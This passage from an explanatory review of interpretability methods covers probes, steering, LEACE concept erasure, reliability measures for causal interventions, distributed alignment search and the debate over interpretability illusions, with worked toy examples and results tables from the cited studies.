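| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
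| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The shared features had a larger effect partly because one of the lists used to choose them was already based on estimated influence on the answer. But that list did poorly by itself, so combining the lists added something. The researchers chose the features in the top row using the probe alone, taking into account each feature's activity as well as its direction. A feature can match the probe's direction closely but contribute almost nothing because it is rarely active. Tiwari and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to rankings by direction. Their results come mainly from one model, layer and autoencoder.

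It is less clear that the features affect the answer by conveying truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The imbalance is partly because the model had answered "True" 710 times, but the rates also differ, since 12% of the "True" answers changed and only 4% of the "False" ones did. The researchers take the consistent direction of the changes as a sign of causal control, but the same pattern would be expected if the features simply made the word "True" more likely. Removing the features reduced accuracy from 40% to 33%, so it did not make the model honest.

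### Adding a variable and predicting the result

Adding a direction to a network's activations and removing it can give different answers about whether the network uses it. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used principal component analysis instead of a probe to find the direction that best separated English from Chinese in each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B. With English prompts, pushing the activations along this direction at layer 18 of 24 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, while random changes of equal size reached only 2.7%. Pushing the other way on Chinese prompts produced English in both the middle and later layers.

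Removing the direction from an early or middle layer had no such effect. The output for Chinese prompts stayed at 89% Chinese characters, and dropped to 18% only when Srivastav removed the direction at the last layer. Steering along the direction in the middle layers was therefore enough to change the output language, but the model didn't need the direction there to produce Chinese. Presumably, later layers can work out the language again from the rest of the prompt after the direction is removed, but strong steering overrides what they would have found. A researcher who had only steered the model might have concluded that it normally settles on a language in those layers, and one who had only removed the direction might have concluded that the direction has no influence there.

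Steering towards Chinese tests only a loose prediction, since many different Chinese sentences would satisfy it. The Othello edits tested a stricter one because changing one disc implies an exact new set of legal moves. Even so, the edits did not distinguish between black/white and mine/yours labels. A counterfactual test therefore has to include cases in which the rival variables imply different outputs.

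Instructions to answer honestly or dishonestly could help distinguish a direction that encodes truth from one that merely favours the word "True" or "False". Suppose a model reliably follows both instructions, and a researcher edits its activations for a true statement so that they encode a false one. The edit should change the answer from "True" to "False" under the honest instruction and from "False" to "True" under the dishonest one. A direction that only favours one word would push the answer the same way both times.

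## How intervention results depend on the assumed representation

A researcher who removes a variable from a network's activations, or replaces its value, has to assume how the activations encode it. If the assumption is wrong, the edit can miss a variable that the network uses, or it can change the output through a mechanism that the network does not otherwise use. An intervention therefore tests both whether the network uses the variable and whether the activations encode it in the assumed way.

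### What linear erasure guarantees

The most precise method for removing a variable is LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure. It relies on a proof in *LEACE* (2023) that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activations. The "if" direction has a short proof. For convex losses, such as squared error and cross-entropy, a probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average prediction. Because the probe is linear, its average prediction for a class is its prediction for the class's average activations. If all classes have the same average activations, this prediction is the same for every class, so always guessing it does at least as well as the probe.

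LEACE makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, and $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ keeps only the directions correlated with the variable, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

This guarantee doesn't ensure that LEACE has removed a concept from the activations. In the Othello toy model, the activations store a disc's owner $m$ and the turn $p$ along separate directions, and the disc's colour is $c = mp$. Colour has zero covariance with every activation, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. The network then plays as before, and a researcher might conclude that it doesn't use the discs on the board, even though erasing $m$ would ruin its moves.

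Even a linear readout can still work after LEACE. Suppose one activation is $+1$ for nine tenths of the "yes" examples and $-9$ for the rest, with the signs reversed for "no". Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the examples correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that information about how examples rank can remain when the class averages are equal; the AUROC here is 0.81. A later layer could apply such a threshold with a single ReLU unit.

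An eraser fitted against one family of nonlinear functions does not reliably stop others from recovering the erased concept. *LEACE* conjectures that, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated, no edit can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information.

### Removing the wrong direction

Older methods, including the iterative nullspace projection used in amnesic probing, remove the direction of a trained probe's weights. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that such a probe can put weight on unrelated features even when the variable's features alone would give 100% accuracy. This happens because common training methods favour a boundary far from the nearest examples.

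Suppose a layer has two activations, a task feature $z_m$ and a concept feature $z_p$, and the concept is present when $z_p$ is positive. The table shows four examples, each written as $(z_m, z_p)$.

| Concept present | Original | Probe's direction removed | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Yes | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| No | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
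| No | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |

A probe that uses only $z_p$ classifies all four examples correctly, and the nearest is 1 away from its boundary. A probe that weights both features equally also classifies them all correctly, but its nearest example is 1.41 away, so training selects it. Removing this second probe's direction replaces the first activation with $(z_m - z_p)/2$. A later layer that used only the task feature now receives a mixture of both features. Two inputs with the same task feature of 1, but concept features of 3 and −3, now give that layer −1 and 2. The network's output would change, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had been using the concept. A second round of removal would erase what remains of both features.

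In this case, LEACE leaves the task feature unchanged and makes the two classes identical. But if the task feature's average also differed between the classes, LEACE would have to change that feature too.

In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that the probe-based method removed more task information as the task and the concept became more correlated, until the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

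The choice of erasure method can also change where a variable seems to matter. *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 parts of speech. The older method removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8, and had its largest effect at layer 11.

### Completeness and selectivity

Researchers can test an edit before drawing conclusions from it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed doing this with validation probes, trained on separate data from the probes that guide the edit. Completeness measures how fully the edit changes the target variable, and selectivity measures how well it preserves another variable:

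$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*), \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_j, P_j)}{m}$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between two probability distributions, from 0 to 1. $\hat P$ is the validation probe's output for the target after the edit, and $P^*$ is the intended output. $P_j$ and $\hat P_j$ are the outputs for the other variable before and after, and $m$ is the largest possible change. If the edit removes a variable instead of replacing its value, $P^*$ gives every value equal probability, and the distance is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an edit that does nothing has high selectivity but low reliability. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.)

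The researchers tested six methods on BERT, which had to choose the right form of a verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target variable was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural. The other variable was whether the noun just before the verb ("keys") was singular or plural. The table gives each method's scores in the last layer, at that method's most reliable setting.

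| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, replaces the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, replaces the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, replaces the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, replaces the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Linear, removes the variable | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
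| RLACE | Linear, removes the variable | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep, a linear method, was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, but all three nonlinear methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9. If a linear edit in a middle layer has little effect, the reason may therefore just be that the edit was incomplete. Canby and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may encode the variable less linearly, although they don't treat the results as proof.

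AlterRep uses the same classifiers as iterative nullspace projection, so its much higher completeness can't be due to better classifiers. Canby and colleagues point out that every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so the validation probes were never trained on activations like those that removal produces. A probe can predict a value with high confidence from activations that no longer contain the variable, so low completeness is ambiguous for removal methods.

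*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M and reported that its own method, HDMI, was more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on most tests.

### Backup copies and pathways

Even perfectly removing a variable can leave the output unchanged, because the network may have a second copy of it or another route for it. One of Sharma and colleagues' grammar networks had such a backup, and it failed completely only when they blocked two connections.

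*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. In the related "hydra effect", other pathways compensate after researchers disable part of a network. The paper contrasts overdetermination with underspecification, in which many explanations fit the same data equally well. Both make explanations non-identifiable. Restricting the kinds of explanation allowed reduces underspecification, while overdetermination requires more targeted interventions, such as removing both copies at once.

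One such intervention removes a variable at every layer, so that later layers can't recover it from what an earlier edit left behind. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing. The researchers started at the first layer and fitted each eraser to the activations produced after the earlier edits. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited network could fail, because each edit changes the activations in later layers. The table shows the effect of erasing parts of speech, in bits of prediction loss per byte of text.

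| Model | No edit | Random removal | LEACE at every layer | Prediction from token frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions did almost no harm, so the damage was specific to the erased directions. But after the edits, the largest Pythia model performed worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model that bad, which suggests the edits also disrupted something else.

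### Matching a network to an algorithm

Removal tests one variable at a time, while causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. It does this by checking whether changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm. A standard task uses sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the book to". The network should continue with the other name, "Mary". One algorithm for this task determines whether the repeated name was the first or second of the two names, then outputs the other one.

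Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for the intermediate variable in the activations:

1. Run the network on a base sentence and on a source sentence in which the repeated name has the other position.
2. Rotate both activation vectors with an orthogonal matrix $R$.
3. Replace the first $k$ rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run.
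5. Compare its answer with the algorithm's answer when the intermediate variable has the source's value.

If $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero, steps 2 to 4 produce

$$h' = R^\top\bigl[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\bigr]$$

In the example, the repeated name is second in the base sentence. After the swap, the algorithm treats the repeated name as first and outputs the second name, so the network should now answer "John". Gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the network's answer matches the algorithm's more often. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new sentence pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

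Unlike a probe, which learns from labels, this method learns from the effects of edits. It still assumes a format, because $R$ can find the variable only in a linear subspace of the chosen size.

### Switching on a dormant pathway

A swap can produce the right output even if researchers haven't found the variable that the network uses. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain that this can happen when the swapped direction combines one that varies with the variable but that no later component reads with another that could affect the output but normally stays constant.

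Suppose these directions are the two coordinates of an activation vector. The source activations are $(1, 0)$, the base activations are $(-1, 0)$, and later layers read only the second coordinate. Swapping either coordinate alone has no effect on the output. But for the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the swap gives

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \bigl(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}}\bigr)v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, 1)$$

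The difference between the runs comes from the first coordinate, and the edit converts part of that difference into a change in the second coordinate, which the network never activates on its own.

They also built a small network that copies its input. For input $x$, its three hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The table shows swaps from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

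| Direction swapped | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap has the same effect on the output as swapping the third unit, although the input normally reaches the output only through the third unit.

In GPT-2, they used distributed alignment search to find two directions for the position of the repeated name, one in an MLP layer and one in the residual stream. Earlier work had found that this MLP layer contributed little to the task. The layer has 3,072 activations but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its activation space has no effect on later layers. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A figure above 100% means the average preference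 reversed.

| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part that later components read | 14% | 128% |
| Only the part that they do not read | 0% | 14% |

In the residual stream, "later components" means the three attention heads that do most of the name copying. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that later components don't read, and swapping the whole layer didn't help at all. The residual stream direction passed both tests. The researchers could also find an MLP direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

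In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the same test would reject the correct direction in the three-unit network. The part of the third unit's direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping along it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8.

This figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the full output of 5, but so does rescaling the readable part of the misleading direction, because both parts point along $(0, 2, 1)$, the only direction that affects the output. Without rescaling, both directions lose more than half their effect. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer writes to many dimensions.

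Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 result is too weak to count as a discovery, because the MLP swap changed only 4.2% of answers. They prefer to measure interchange intervention accuracy, since a preference can shrink a lot without changing any answer. For example, a probability that falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often share a task, so three effects of this size could together change an answer. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where the same method changed 70–75% of answers.

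A more basic disagreement is whether the MLP direction is an illusion. The layer could contain two directions that both carry the variable and normally cancel each other's effects. If so, the swap would reveal real structure by changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because the same argument would imply cancelling pairs in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where information from earlier components can't bypass the edit within the same position, and checking any result with other methods.

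### Aligning random networks

With a linear map, distributed alignment search can be misled by particular directions. With an unrestricted map, it can find almost any algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function and proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it:

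- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output.
- The network's layers can be matched to the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, no layer loses information about the input, so an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm's variables itself. A swap then creates combinations that no ordinary input produces, and the map's inverse can send each one to an activation vector that yields the answer the algorithm predicts. The proof resembles the earlier argument that an unlimited probe can read anything from BERT, except that here the map also controls the output.

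Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. They trained a small network to take two pairs of vectors and decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. They then tested whether the network implemented an algorithm that computes each comparison separately. With a rotation, accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the comparisons. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. With the most complex maps, it exceeded 80% even when the network's weights were random.

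The result was stronger for language models. On the task with two names, nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to do the task. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task.

An alignment was harder to learn for an algorithm that copied the first vector and computed the answer from it, and accuracy stayed near 50% with all three types of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small, since the first vector seemed to be present in the activations.

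The maps also worked on new sentences, so an ordinary held-out test did not expose them. But their accuracy was low when the training and test sentences used different names. One answer to the dilemma is therefore to require that a map transfer to new kinds of input. Wu and colleagues had already criticised an experiment on factual recall for fitting a direction to a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. However, even when the mechanism is real, a map may fail to transfer simply because its training examples were not varied enough. Makelov and colleagues found that even linear searches can overfit when the training data contain few names.

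### Reasons for limiting the map

The other answer is to limit the map in advance, which requires a reason for the limit. The strictest limit allows only individual units. Some units have a clear meaning by themselves, but many variables are spread across units, and a unit-by-unit search would miss them.

Limiting the assumed representation to linear subspaces is more common. One argument for this limit is that later components begin by taking weighted sums of the activations. Lee and colleagues' survey also describes a mathematical argument. A variable can be linear in three senses: its values differ along a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure it, or adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that a suitable way of measuring angles unifies these senses. Like other theory of this kind, the proof covers only the last layer, and Canby and colleagues' results give a reason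 not to extend it to the middle layers.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments offer some empirical support for limiting the map to linear functions. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the task, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. The researchers say this makes the linear account intuitively more attractive, but they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear map was also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so it may have done part of the task too.

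The structure of some variables can limit which maps to consider. Days of the week suggest a circle, and a map restricted to circles has far less freedom than an arbitrary function. When a variable has no obvious structure, researchers can try increasingly complex maps and report the accuracy of each, but they have no agreed rule for how much accuracy justifies an extra layer. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend deciding case by case.

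Testing on copies of the network with random weights is a minimum standard for any type of map, as it is for probes. If a type of map succeeds only on the trained network, the result still depends on the assumed format, but the map's flexibility alone is much less likely to explain it.
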